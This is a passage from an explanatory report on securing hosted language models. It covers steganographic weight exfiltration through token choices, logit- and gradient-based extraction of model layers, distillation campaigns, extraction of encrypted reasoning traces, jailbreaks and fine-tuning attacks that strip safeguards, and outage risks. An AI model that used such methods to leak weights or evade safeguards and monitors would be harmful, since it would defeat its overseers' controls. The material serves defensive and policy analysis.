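A thief who controls the server could also hide the weights in the answers it has to send to customers. Malicious software could choose each token based on a piece of the weights instead of at random. If two words would fit equally well, for example, choosing the first could stand for 0 and the second for 1. The answer would still read normally, and an accomplice posing as a customer could collect the bits.

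A provider can check for stolen data hidden in a server's answers by fixing in advance the random numbers that the server must use. A second, trusted computer then regenerates some of the answers with the same model and random numbers, and compares the tokens. The two computers will not always agree, even when nobody has tampered with the server, because tiny rounding differences can change the result when the choice between two tokens is close. A thief who knows the random numbers can hide data in just those close choices.

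*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) presents a statistical test that a provider can apply after every answer while keeping the overall chance of a false alarm below a chosen level. In experiments on four models, the test quickly detected every simulated server that ignored the agreed random numbers. It did less well against attackers who took those numbers into account, some of whom sent a few hundredths of a bit per token without setting off the alarm within 250 responses.

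At 0.03 bits per token, sending one terabyte would take about 270 trillion tokens. A compromised server producing 10,000 tokens per second would need more than 800 years, although a thousand such servers together could finish in about ten months. But a 256-bit encryption key would fit into about 8,500 tokens, or a few long answers. Similarly, RAND reports that many experts think a computer's electrical or radio emissions leak too little data for an attacker to steal the weights, but the emissions can reveal a key that decrypts them.

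In the October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic said it had built a prototype of this kind of check, which runs on its live service and checks that outputs come from a particular set of weights. It also began signing all its internal token traffic to make tampering detectable, and this has so far revealed one harmless glitch. In May, the company had doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had tested some of its main workflows under network isolation and planned to move systems that run models into isolated environments soon, though it had put less work into the accompanying physical security.

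### What token probabilities reveal

A customer who breaks into nothing can still learn about the weights if the provider returns enough detail with each answer. Carlini and colleagues showed how in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), which examines the last step of the calculation. The earlier layers turn the prompt $p$ into a list of $h$ numbers called the hidden vector, $g(p)$. The last layer multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix $W$ to get a logit for each token in the vocabulary:

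$$z = W \cdot g(p)$$

A model may produce 100,000 logits, one for each token in its vocabulary, but it computes them from a hidden vector of only a few thousand numbers, so they contain no more information than that vector. By collecting the logits from many queries, a customer can find out how long the hidden vector is.

Take a toy model with four tokens and two hidden numbers, $a$ and $b$, whose last layer produces the logits $(a,\ b,\ a+b,\ 2a-b)$. The customer sees only the logits:

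| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | Logits (visible) |
|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0) |
| Second | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5) |
| Third | (2, 2) | (2, 2, 4, 2) |

The third list of logits equals 0.8 times the first plus 0.4 times the second. Every further prompt would give another weighted sum of the first two lists, so the customer can conclude that the hidden vector has two numbers.

The customer also recovers the last layer, $W$, up to an unknown $h \times h$ transformation. A matrix whose columns are the first two lists can produce every set of logits that the real model can. It isn't the same matrix as $W$, because the customer can't tell from the logits how the model scales and mixes its hidden numbers. For example, if the provider doubled every number in $W$ and halved every hidden vector, the logits would not change.

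Few providers ever returned complete logits, but some returned the logarithms of the probabilities for the few most likely tokens, which differ from the logits only by a constant. OpenAI's API also let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. By combining these functions, a customer could reconstruct the full list of logits. Carlini and colleagues used this approach to recover the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20, and found that the models' hidden vectors had 1,024 and 2,048 numbers respectively. They also found the hidden size of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost under $2,000.

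Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently reached a similar result in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). They estimated GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden size at about 4,096 and the cost of such an attack at under $1,000. They also noted that the pattern in a model's logits works like a fingerprint, which customers could use to detect unannounced changes to the model.

OpenAI and Google have since made the attack harder by changing their APIs in response to the work by Carlini and colleagues. A provider can stop customers from combining adjusted scores with returned probabilities, return fewer probabilities, or return none. RAND's SL4 list includes adding a little random noise to the probabilities. These restrictions also affect honest customers, who use token probabilities to judge how confident a model is in its answer.

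The attack recovered only a small part of each model. In a model with a trillion weights, a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and a hidden size of 10,000, for example, the last layer would contain 1.5 billion weights, or 0.15% of the total, and would be of little use without the rest. The method depends on the last step being a simple multiplication. The earlier layers also include other kinds of steps, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to those layers.

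### What gradients reveal

Gradients would reveal more than logits. For example, a simple model might multiply each input by a weight and add up the results, $f(x) = w \cdot x$, with $w = (2, -1, 3)$. A customer who sees only the output needs three queries to find the weights. The gradient with respect to the input measures how fast the output changes as each input changes. Those rates are 2, −1 and 3, so a single gradient query reveals all the weights, however many there are.

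Real networks are not that simple, but gradients can expose their parts too. Many networks contain units that output zero until their input becomes positive. Consider a network with two such units:

$$f(x) = \max(0,\ x_1 + 2x_2) + \max(0,\ 3x_1 - x_2)$$

At the input $(1, 1)$, both units are active and the gradient is $(4, 1)$. At $(-1, 1)$, only the first unit is active, so the gradient $(1, 2)$ equals its weights. Subtracting this gradient from the first gives $(3, -1)$, the second unit's weights.

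Milli, Schmidt, Dragan and Hardt turned this idea into a proof in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2019). They showed that someone who can request gradients can reconstruct a network with one hidden layer of $h$ such units, using a number of queries that grows roughly as $h \log h$ and does not depend on how many inputs the network has. In experiments, their practical methods needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than methods that used only the network's predictions.

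Gradients would also let a customer recover a language model's last layer without the unknown transformation that remained after the attack on logits. Suppose a provider returned the gradient of the error with respect to the hidden vector. This gradient is $W^{\top}(p - y)$, where $p$ now stands for the model's probabilities and $y$ has a 1 for the correct token and a 0 for every other. If a customer submits the same prompt twice, naming a different token as correct each time, the difference between the two gradients is the difference between two rows of $W$. Repeating this for every token reveals the whole matrix, apart from an offset common to all rows that has no effect on the probabilities.

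RAND's SL3 measures would let only trusted researchers at a company compute gradients through a restricted interface. RAND also warns that the weights are easy to extract if code lets an engineer run the model with any error function they choose and returns the error.

None of this shows that anyone could rebuild a frontier model from its gradients. The proof by Milli and colleagues covers networks with one hidden layer, while a large language model has dozens of more complicated layers. The subtraction also relies on units that switch on abruptly, whereas many language models use units that switch on gradually. A provider could make the task harder by rounding the gradients, adding noise or limiting the number of queries.

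Experts interviewed by RAND disagreed about how feasible it is to recover a whole model through queries, with answers ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible. A token from a vocabulary of 150,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, so a four-bit copy of a trillion weights would need at least 230 billion tokens of output. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, that would cost $2.3 million, which a state or a rival company could afford. One account limited to 100 tokens per second would need more than 70 years, but an attacker could open many accounts. Real answers contain far less new information than this maximum, so the true cost would be much higher. The main protection is that nobody is known to have a practical method for working out the weights of every layer from the model's outputs. An attacker who doesn't need the weights themselves can instead copy the model's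 behaviour through distillation.

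## What does black-box access fail to prevent?

The largest gap in black-box access is distillation, which means training a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. Distillation needs only the teacher's answers, so a provider that sells answers can make copying harder but can't rule it out. Customers have also found prompts that bypass a hosted model's safety training, and some have used hosted fine-tuning to weaken that training.

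### Learning from the answers

A developer can distil a hosted model by sending it many prompts, saving the replies and training a student model on them as on any other text. This training uses only the student's gradients, which the developer already has.

Withholding token probabilities slows distillation without stopping it. Suppose the teacher gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the student gives them 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. If the student's developer could see the teacher's probabilities, the gradient for the student's three logits would be the student's list minus the teacher's:

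$$(0.2 - 0.67,\ 0.5 - 0.24,\ 0.3 - 0.09) = (-0.47,\ 0.26,\ 0.21)$$

Training would therefore raise the first logit and lower the other two. A developer who sees only text gets a cruder gradient from each answer. When the teacher picks the first token, for example, the gradient is (−0.8, 0.5, 0.3). If the server picks tokens at their true probabilities, it picks the first 67% of the time, the second 24% and the third 9%, so the three gradients average out to (−0.47, 0.26, 0.21). With enough answers, the student learns the same thing from text alone.

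A student model learns more from reasoning traces than from final answers. The answer to a hard problem may be one number or a few lines of code, which shows the student little about how to find it. A trace also contains the attempts, checks and corrections that led to the answer, and the student can learn to imitate them.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both measured how much the full trace adds. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) describes its experiment, and *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (日本時事新聞, 2026) gives the figures. The teacher was an Astra-class OpenAI model working on programming and defensive security tasks. One copy of a student model trained on the teacher's full traces, and another copy trained on the summaries that customers can see. Both copies then had a little reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, and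 took two tests of hacking skill. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports Anthropic's experiment, which used traces from Claude Opus 4.8 and a programming test.

| Test of the student | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench, after it | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench, after it, with much less room to reason | 18.0% | 13.6% |
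| SEC-bench Pro, before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro, after it | 30.6% | 38.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified (Anthropic's experiment) | 71.8% | 80.4% |

In most rows, the students trained on full traces score several points higher than those trained on summaries. The exception is the third row, where OpenAI limited the students to about 16,000 tokens of reasoning instead of about 520,000. The student trained on full traces may have learned to reason at length and run out of tokens. The students trained on summaries also did fairly well, which matters more for the value of hiding traces. On the programming test, the student trained on summaries scored about nine-tenths as high as the one trained on full traces. These comparisons don't show how much it learned from the summaries, since that depends on how good it was before training.

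Besides having a teacher model write examples, developers can use it to create practice tasks or grade a student model's work. The grades can then serve as rewards in reinforcement learning.

A student model may learn the teacher's skills without its safeguards. A student trained on thousands of good programming answers has few refusals to imitate, and the teacher's filters and account checks stay on the provider's servers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body for the leading AI companies, describes a risk that capabilities spread without the safety measures. The student's developer can add its own refusal training, but this gives little protection if the developer then publishes the weights.

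### The campaigns of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of copying from Claude. The company counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts: more than 13 million by MiniMax, more than 3.4 million by Moonshot and more than 150,000 by DeepSeek. All three wanted Claude's skill at programming or at working through problems. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers and write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished reply.

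The average account made only about 670 exchanges, which a busy programmer could make in legitimate work. The prompts also looked ordinary. Anthropic's approximate example asks for careful data analysis with transparent reasoning. Anthropic says such a prompt became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Because Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, the developers went through resellers that spread requests over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

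Copying on this scale is cheap. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, the resulting 32 billion tokens would cost $320,000 at $10 per million. A distiller can also change targets quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Anthropic attributed the campaigns with "high confidence". It matched request data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, traced DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers, and compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with that company's product plans. This evidence is fairly specific, but outsiders can't check it. Other providers report similar activity. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that Google found a single campaign that had sent Gemini more than 100,000 requests.

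In September, three US agencies published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). It says DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The companies allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers, switched automatically to another route when one was blocked, and checked the answers for signs that the provider had tampered with them. The advisory also says Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

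Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, but those two models came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use. The main accusation still agrees with the companies' own reports, but these inconsistencies are a reason not to rely on the advisory for exactly who copied what and when.

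On 30 September, OpenAI reported a different kind of campaign in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. It targeted reasoning traces that OpenAI had encrypted so that customers couldn't read them. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI first saw low-level activity on 1 July, then 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully stopped the operation, it had identified 15,000 suspicious users. OpenAI has not said how many of the 16,000 prompts succeeded.

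The operators got the model to reveal its encrypted reasoning, without breaking the encryption or getting into a database. An AI service often keeps no memory of a conversation between requests, so the customer's program sends back the earlier messages each time. Some providers include the model's reasoning with those messages, as an encrypted block that the customer can send back but not read. The model has to be able to read the block, and the operators found a way to make it repeat the contents in plain text. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw, which it says other companies' models share.

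OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of this activity to people working for Moonshot, but published no evidence and told Johnson it was withholding further information for security reasons. Its case against Moonshot is therefore harder to judge than Anthropic's. Johnson asked Moonshot for comment, but the article includes no reply.

### Guarding the reasoning

The providers' new defences mostly protect reasoning traces. Providers can't withhold the final answers, which are what customers pay for.

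Anthropic announced its defences on 12 October in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). One of them ties each encrypted block to the conversation that produced it, as Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains to developers. The server returns an error if the block comes back with different instructions, tools or earlier messages. On some models, the server reads a block only for the account that created it or a linked account, so a distiller whose account is banned can't reuse its blocks from an unlinked one.

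A second defence uses two classifiers in sequence to detect attempts to prompt the model to reveal its reasoning. 许 reports that it has caught requests to translate earlier reasoning into another language, for example. Anthropic also tightens the usage limits of accounts that keep trying, and has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack.

Anthropic says that "early evidence" suggests a fall of 90 to 99% in the data that distillers harvest. The Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company's more precise claim that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. This figure covers only the extraction that Anthropic can detect, so it would exclude a distiller who has learned to look like an ordinary customer. It also excludes final answers, from which a student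 model can still learn a good deal.

OpenAI tested its defences by having six AI models attack them. The attackers saw only what an outside customer would see and adapted to each reply. Against GPT-6 Astra with its September launch defences, they extracted the reasoning behind an earlier answer 54.0% of the time, on average. Against GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, they succeeded 0.2% of the time. If each of the 16,000 prompts in July had been one such attack, about 8,600 would have succeeded at the older rate and 32 at the newer one. For reasoning about the current question, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

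That is a large improvement, even if we allow for OpenAI designing and scoring the test itself. The newer system has a different model and different defences, so the figures don't show which caused the improvement. Human attackers may also think of methods that the six models missed. OpenAI closes thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

### What honest customers pay

Measures against distillation also affect customers who have never distilled anything, most obviously by hiding the model's reasoning from them. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that users pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to supervise AI agents, because a trace often gives the first sign that an agent has stopped following its instructions. A summary may omit that sign. The provider can still read the full trace, so noticing such problems becomes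 the job of the provider, who often doesn't know what the agent was supposed to do, instead of the customer, who does.

Developers also have to change working software. Programs that run an agent for hours commonly shorten the early part of the conversation to save money, or change the agent's tools partway through. On Anthropic's newest models, these changes now cause an error unless the developer agrees to let the server drop the affected reasoning. Anthropic warns that dropping it can greatly increase the number of tokens the model produces, because the model may have to repeat the reasoning. OpenAI drops the reasoning automatically and says this can raise costs, lengthen waits and sometimes make answers worse. Both companies offer their own tools for shortening conversations without this penalty, which solves the problem for developers willing to depend more on the provider.

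Safeguards also block some legitimate requests that look like attacks. Anthropic says its extraction classifier wrongly blocks under 0.1% of legitimate requests, so a developer who sends a million a month could have up to 1,000 blocked. Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has charged for requests blocked by any safeguard with an error rate below 0.1%. This makes repeated attacks expensive, but customers also pay when their requests are blocked by mistake. 日本時事新聞 notes that OpenAI's November document gives no rate for wrongly blocked requests, so customers can't compare the two companies on this.

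The US agencies also advise providers to "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers, so that the data is less useful for training. A customer under false suspicion would then get worse answers without knowing it. A forum post, *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, criticizes a similar practice at Anthropic. When the company's classifiers flagged a request about hacking, biology and chemistry, or distillation, Anthropic switched to a weaker model and told the user. For requests about developing advanced language models, however, it made the model less helpful without telling the user. The post argues that the line between such work and other AI research is too blurred for a classifier to draw reliably, and that Anthropic's classifiers have a history of false alarms.

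OpenAI also rewrote its usage policies, effective 20 November. Customers may not use its models to create, grade or select training data or tasks for a competing model, even on someone else's behalf. Companies that resell direct access to its models need approval in advance.

Blocking distillers also costs the provider money. 许 reports that Anthropic gave up "meaningful" revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of distillers' traffic. At $10 per million tokens, each trillion would be worth $10 million. Anthropic points out that a distiller is a paying customer, so a company that does nothing keeps that revenue and avoids the cost of defences. A distiller that one provider blocks can also move to another with weaker protection.

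### How much does distillation explain?

Accounts differ on how much distillation has contributed to China's AI progress. The US agencies call it the "core" of the Chinese companies' strategy, while security expert Dmitri Alperovitch, writing in Just Security, calls it "part of the reason" for the country's rapid progress. Reuters (2026), in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, quotes one unnamed US official who said the US government sees it as the main reason the gap has narrowed, and two people familiar with Chinese developers who called it one factor among several. In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

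The officials have a point that distillation is an ordinary technique. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, notes that developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models and that OpenAI has offered distillation tools to its business customers. Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, written by a developer of the open Olmo models, says that Olmo learned from a mix of open and closed models and that much of Nvidia's Nemotron came from Chinese ones. It also quotes Elon Musk, who was asked in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology and replied that AI companies generally do this. The American companies object to the unauthorised use of their models through false accounts, and that objection holds even if the technique is ordinary.

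The amounts of data can support either side. According to DeepSeek's technical report, V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in its first and longest stage. At 2,000 tokens each, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek would come to 300 million tokens, about a fifty-thousandth of that. But Anthropic could count only the exchanges with Claude that it noticed. Developers also tend to use distilled data late in training, when a small amount of good material can change a model's behaviour considerably. The experiments with full traces and summaries support this, since the two students differed only in that material and ended up several points apart.

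*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) urges governments to find out how much distillation contributes to the threat before restricting AI models because of it. The companies that publish most of the evidence are not neutral. Anthropic uses its findings to argue for tighter controls on chip exports. It says distillation makes Chinese progress look more independent than it is and requires advanced chips anyway. OpenAI also supports such controls, along with sanctions on foreign distillers.

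The effect of the new defences may eventually provide better evidence of how much distillation matters. If they have really cut the collection of models' reasoning by 90% or more since the autumn, developers that depended on it should fall further behind with models trained entirely after that. If the gap stays the same, either distillation mattered less than the agencies believe, or final answers and summaries are enough for it to work. It is too early to tell, because models released in late 2026 could still draw on data collected before the defences existed.

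However the dispute is settled, keeping the weights on a server gives the provider a lead over its imitators and lets it charge for that lead, but they will still gain some of the model's abilities.

### Getting past the safeguards with a prompt

Other customers want a harmful answer for their own use, not for building a model. A prompt that defeats a model's safeguards is called a jailbreak, and one that works on almost any forbidden request is a universal jailbreak. Some attackers find jailbreaks with the help of another model's gradients, but many only need to keep trying prompts by hand. A model learns to refuse from examples, and people keep finding ways of asking that the examples didn't cover.

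Providers therefore add separate classifiers that read the prompt and the answer. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* said in 2025 that the company needed them because there were "still no fully robust deep-learning models in production". In its test of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded against Claude without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers increased the computation required by about 24%. Anthropic then invited the public to try to make a demonstration version answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of 339 participants, four got answers to all eight within about a week, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

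A prompt and its answer may each look harmless when checked separately. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a classifier that reads both together, which cut successful jailbreaks by human testers by more than half but used 50% more computing. Anthropic reduced this by having a classifier that needs little computing screen every exchange and pass only the suspicious ones to the classifier that needs more. If the first stage added 1% to the computing and passed on one exchange in 50, the two stages together would add about 2%. False alarms at the first stage do little harm because they lead to a second check instead of a refusal.

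The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, has seen similar progress. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 said its testers had found universal jailbreaks for every system they had examined, though the effort required had risen sharply in some cases. The testers needed about ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards on biological misuse, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later. Protection varied a good deal between companies and kinds of request.

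A jailbreak that takes seven hours of expert work to find would deter most casual users but not a determined group. An attacker would also have to spend those hours sending suspicious requests from an account that the provider could close. A successful jailbreak gives the attacker less than a stolen or downloaded model would, because answers come one at a time and the provider can block the method once it notices. It is unclear how often providers notice. In testimony to a US Senate committee, Toner (2026) described the leading companies' efforts against misuse as having "mixed success" and said that stricter prevention makes a product harder to use.

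OpenAI's tests of reasoning extraction show that protection against such attacks still varies widely between releases. In September 2026, attackers using only prompts got past a leading model's launch defences more than half the time. Two months later, they almost always failed. A provider that controls the server can make such an improvement without waiting for users to install anything, but OpenAI had already released the weaker version.

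### Fine-tuning on the provider's servers

Hosted fine-tuning opens a more direct route, because the customer's examples change the same weights that hold the model's habit of refusing.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using ten training examples and spending less than 20 cents. Ordinary, harmless training data also weakened the safeguards, though by less, as it does with downloaded models.

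A provider can screen fine-tuning examples for harmful content, which would catch the crudest attacks. In *Covert Malicious Finetuning*, Halawi, Wei and colleagues (2024) evaded this screening with training data in which each example looked innocent by itself. The fine-tuned GPT-4 followed harmful instructions 99% of the time when they were disguised and otherwise behaved normally, so it passed safety tests after training. Filters on its inputs and outputs did not recognise the disguised text.

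These results are old and the models have since been replaced, but later work suggests that the problem remains. Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-Tuning*, fine-tuned models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic through the companies' services and got detailed answers to seriously harmful requests. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs*, argued that checking examples one at a time can never be enough. Their attack on OpenAI's service used only harmless-looking samples, with the harmful information contained solely in the pattern across them. It got the model to answer harmful multiple-choice questions and evaded a monitoring system that had caught other fine-tuning attacks. Multiple-choice answers are much less useful to an attacker than full instructions, so this attack matters more as an argument about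 the limits of screening than as a practical threat.

A provider can limit the training itself, which helped in some of the *TamperBench* experiments. It can also look for patterns across a customer's whole set of examples, test the changed model before anyone uses it, and delete it later. It can restrict fine-tuning to vetted customers, but an honest customer may still weaken the safeguards by accident. There are few public tests of how well these measures work together on the newest hosted models. A provider that wants to be certain can stop offering fine-tuning, as OpenAI is doing with its self-serve service.

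## Does central hosting remove single points of failure or create them?

A single point of failure is a part whose breakdown brings down the whole system. Central hosting can both remove such points, as its supporters say, and create them, as its critics say, because the supporters are usually talking about secrecy and the critics about availability. The weights stop being secret as soon as any one copy leaks, so extra copies make them harder to keep secret. Extra copies also make the model easier to keep running, because it becomes unavailable only when every copy is out of action.

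Suppose $n$ independent sites each hold a copy of the weights. If each site has a chance $p$ of leaking them in a year, the chance that at least one does is $1-(1-p)^n$. If each site is down for a fraction $q$ of the time, all are down at once for a fraction $q^n$ of the time. The table uses made-up but plausible values of 1% for $p$ and 0.5% for $q$.

| Independent sites | Chance of a leak in a year | Time per year with no site working |
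|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 44 hours |
| 2 | 2% | 13 minutes |
| 3 | 3% | 4 seconds |
| 50 | 39% | Practically none |

### One place to guard and repair

Suppose a developer let fifty customers run its model on their own premises. If every customer guarded the weights as well as the developer does, with about a 1% chance of a leak per site each year, the chance of losing the weights within a year would be 39%. Few customers would guard them that well, and at 3% per site the chance would be 78%. LLaMA and the Mistral model both leaked from copies held by outsiders.

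A hosted model is rarely in one place either, since every data centre that runs it needs the weights. IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic rents computing power at two SpaceX data centres and also buys it from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If ten sites each had an independent 1% chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be nearly 10%. However, the provider chooses the sites and sets the same rules for all of them, which it could not easily do with fifty customers.

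Central control also lets the provider fix a flaw for all users at once. Anthropic did this in the summer of 2026 after the US government became concerned about a way to bypass its Fable 5 model's safeguards. *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (Kanchwala) reports that the company added a new classifier to block exploit attempts before restoring access worldwide.

Mistakes on a central host spread just as fast. On 3 September 2026, a routing error at OpenAI cut some users off from ChatGPT and the company's programming tool, Codex, on several platforms at once. OpenAI applied a fix after 34 minutes. A faulty update to a downloaded model would affect only the people who had installed it.

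### When the provider stops working

For the user of a hosted model, the provider is the single point of failure. A service that works 99.5% of the time is down for about 44 hours a year. That hardly matters to someone drafting an email, but a company whose customer service or programming depends on the model may have to stop work.

The week of 23 November 2026 was fairly ordinary for service problems. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026), an outage tracker entry, records elevated errors across Anthropic's models from 09:50 to 11:08 UTC. IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) lists errors in conversations on paid ChatGPT plans from 15:50 to 16:39 the same day. IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026) records further problems two days later, lasting 4 hours and 24 minutes.

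These times overstate what a typical user lost, so adding them up would make the services look less reliable than they are. In all three cases, the most severe status the tracker recorded was that some users reported problems, and it counts an incident as continuing until everything looks normal. Anthropic deployed its fix 18 minutes after the trouble began, an hour before the tracker's end time.

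The two incidents on 23 November did not overlap, so a customer able to switch between Claude and ChatGPT could have kept working through both. Switching to another Claude model would probably not have helped, because Anthropic's notice covered current models from the largest, Mythos 5.2, to the smallest, Haiku 5.5.

### Why a second provider may fail too

A second provider can greatly reduce downtime, but how much depends heavily on whether the two services fail independently. If they do, and each works 99.5% of the time, both are down at once for 0.5% of 0.5% of the year, which is about 13 minutes.

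Suppose that a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from a cause they share, such as a data centre or a network company. Both would then be down at the same time for about 4.6 hours a year, some twenty times as long as if their failures were independent, even though neither provider has become less reliable.

On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries web traffic for many other businesses, disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude. Cloudflare traced the fault to an oversized file in its bot-detection system. A customer who had signed up with both AI companies as a precaution could have lost access to both, although nothing was wrong with either model.

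The outages of 3 September 2026 are a less clear case. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, all had outages that morning. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) notes that single outages are common but that it is unusual for all three services to fail at once. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that some of Grok's services were disrupted for about three and a half hours, and gives the companies' explanations. SpaceXAI said its computing centre in Memphis had failed, and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem, and OpenAI blamed the routing error.

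Anthropic, one of SpaceX's largest computing customers, pays $1.25 billion a month to use Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centres in the Memphis area. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX had struggled to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres for its own AI work. It is therefore plausible that one failure in Memphis interrupted both Grok and Claude, but nobody has confirmed this. *Pannes quasi simultanées chez Claude, ChatGPT et Grok* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to comment, and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether the timing was a coincidence or due to a dependency that outsiders can't see. OpenAI's routing error looks like a separate problem.

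Customers have trouble finding out about such links, even when they ask. Providers compete for the same scarce chips and rent them from each other. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that SpaceX now gets more than half its revenue from these rentals, so Claude, Gemini and Grok all belong to companies that rely on its computers to some extent. These arrangements can also change quickly. Anthropic can end its SpaceX contract with 90 days' notice, so a customer who has checked where its two providers run their models may have to check again a few months later.

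*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts 156 severe incidents in hosted AI services into four kinds: failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, and day-to-day operations. A second provider should help with a wrong setting or an operator's mistake, which normally affects one company. It helps less with infrastructure failures, because two companies may depend on the same supplier.

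### Losing access by decision

An outage is an accident, and the provider wants to end it as quickly as its customers do. Customers can also lose a model because someone deliberately ends their access to it.

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all its customers to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, but said the government's letter gave no specific details and that the demonstration it had seen uncovered only a few minor, known flaws.

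*US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that access began to return on 1 July. Customers had been without the two models for more than 18 days, about as much downtime as a service with 99.5% availability would have in ten years. An estimate based on past technical failures would not have included this risk. Customers with a second provider could have switched, but a similar order to several American companies would have left them without a leading hosted model to switch to.

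Cut-offs of individual accounts are far more common. 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026) reports that, according to figures Anthropic published in July, the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and granted 42,000. 新智元 takes the low success rate of about 10.5% as a sign that Anthropic would rather ban many innocent users than miss one guilty one.

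The figures don't support that conclusion. Spammers and resellers can open accounts in bulk, so most of the bans may have been deserved, and an unsuccessful appeal may have lacked merit. But the 42,000 successful appeals are a reasonable minimum for the number of mistakes, since some wrongly banned users probably never appealed. That is a lot of people, though the rate is low, at less than 0.4% of the bans.

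Users may also lose access because of where they come from. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes complaints from people who say Anthropic blocked their accounts after they proved their identity with Russian documents. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reports that one was a paying subscriber in New Zealand and that Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason. Other explanations are possible. Someone running a downloaded model would not have had to pass the check.

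### Retired models

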